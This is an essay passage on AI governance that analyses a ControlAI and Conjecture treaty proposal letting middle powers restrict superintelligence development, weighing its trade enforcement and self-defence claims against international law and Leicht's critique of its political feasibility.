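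Researchers at ControlAI and Conjecture, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a treaty that would let middle powers act without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once its members together had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. India, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Brazil would probably meet both conditions together. All the countries of Africa together would meet neither, since they have slightly under 20% of the world's population and about 3% of its output.

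Members would accept checks on their own AI development and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries that didn't. They would agree on red lines and respond together whenever a country crossed one, starting with tighter export controls and ending with complete economic isolation. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, until even a superpower might prefer to join. In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

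This proposal meets the condition about enforcers better than the others, because its members would give up superintelligence before asking a superpower to do the same. Their trade measures would probably be lawful unless a trade treaty forbade them, since the International Court of Justice has left states largely free to stop trading with one another. The claim to self-defence is as weak as MIRI's, because a group of countries can't change how the UN Charter applies to the United States by agreeing among themselves. Using force against a nuclear power could also cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

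A rival great power would be more likely to try to force compliance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even military strikes to stop one another from racing to superintelligence. Such an attack might not help Ghana, because a government that had crippled its rival's project might continue its own.

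Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the ControlAI and Conjecture paper honest about what stopping a superpower would take, but an "outright impossible sell". He argues that members would have to risk everything with no way to back out, and that any of them could gain a great deal by defecting. He sees no way that the US government "lets any other country dictate what it does on AI". He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers defend themselves against misuse and plan for the economic effects.

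Leicht is probably right about the politics, at least for now. He acknowledges that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. He adds that they might feel they had no other choice if their prospects became bad enough. His criticism concerns what the middle powers could achieve, not what they would be entitled to do. An American government that wouldn't let foreigners limit its AI development, even to prevent extinction, would have little ground to complain if India refused too.
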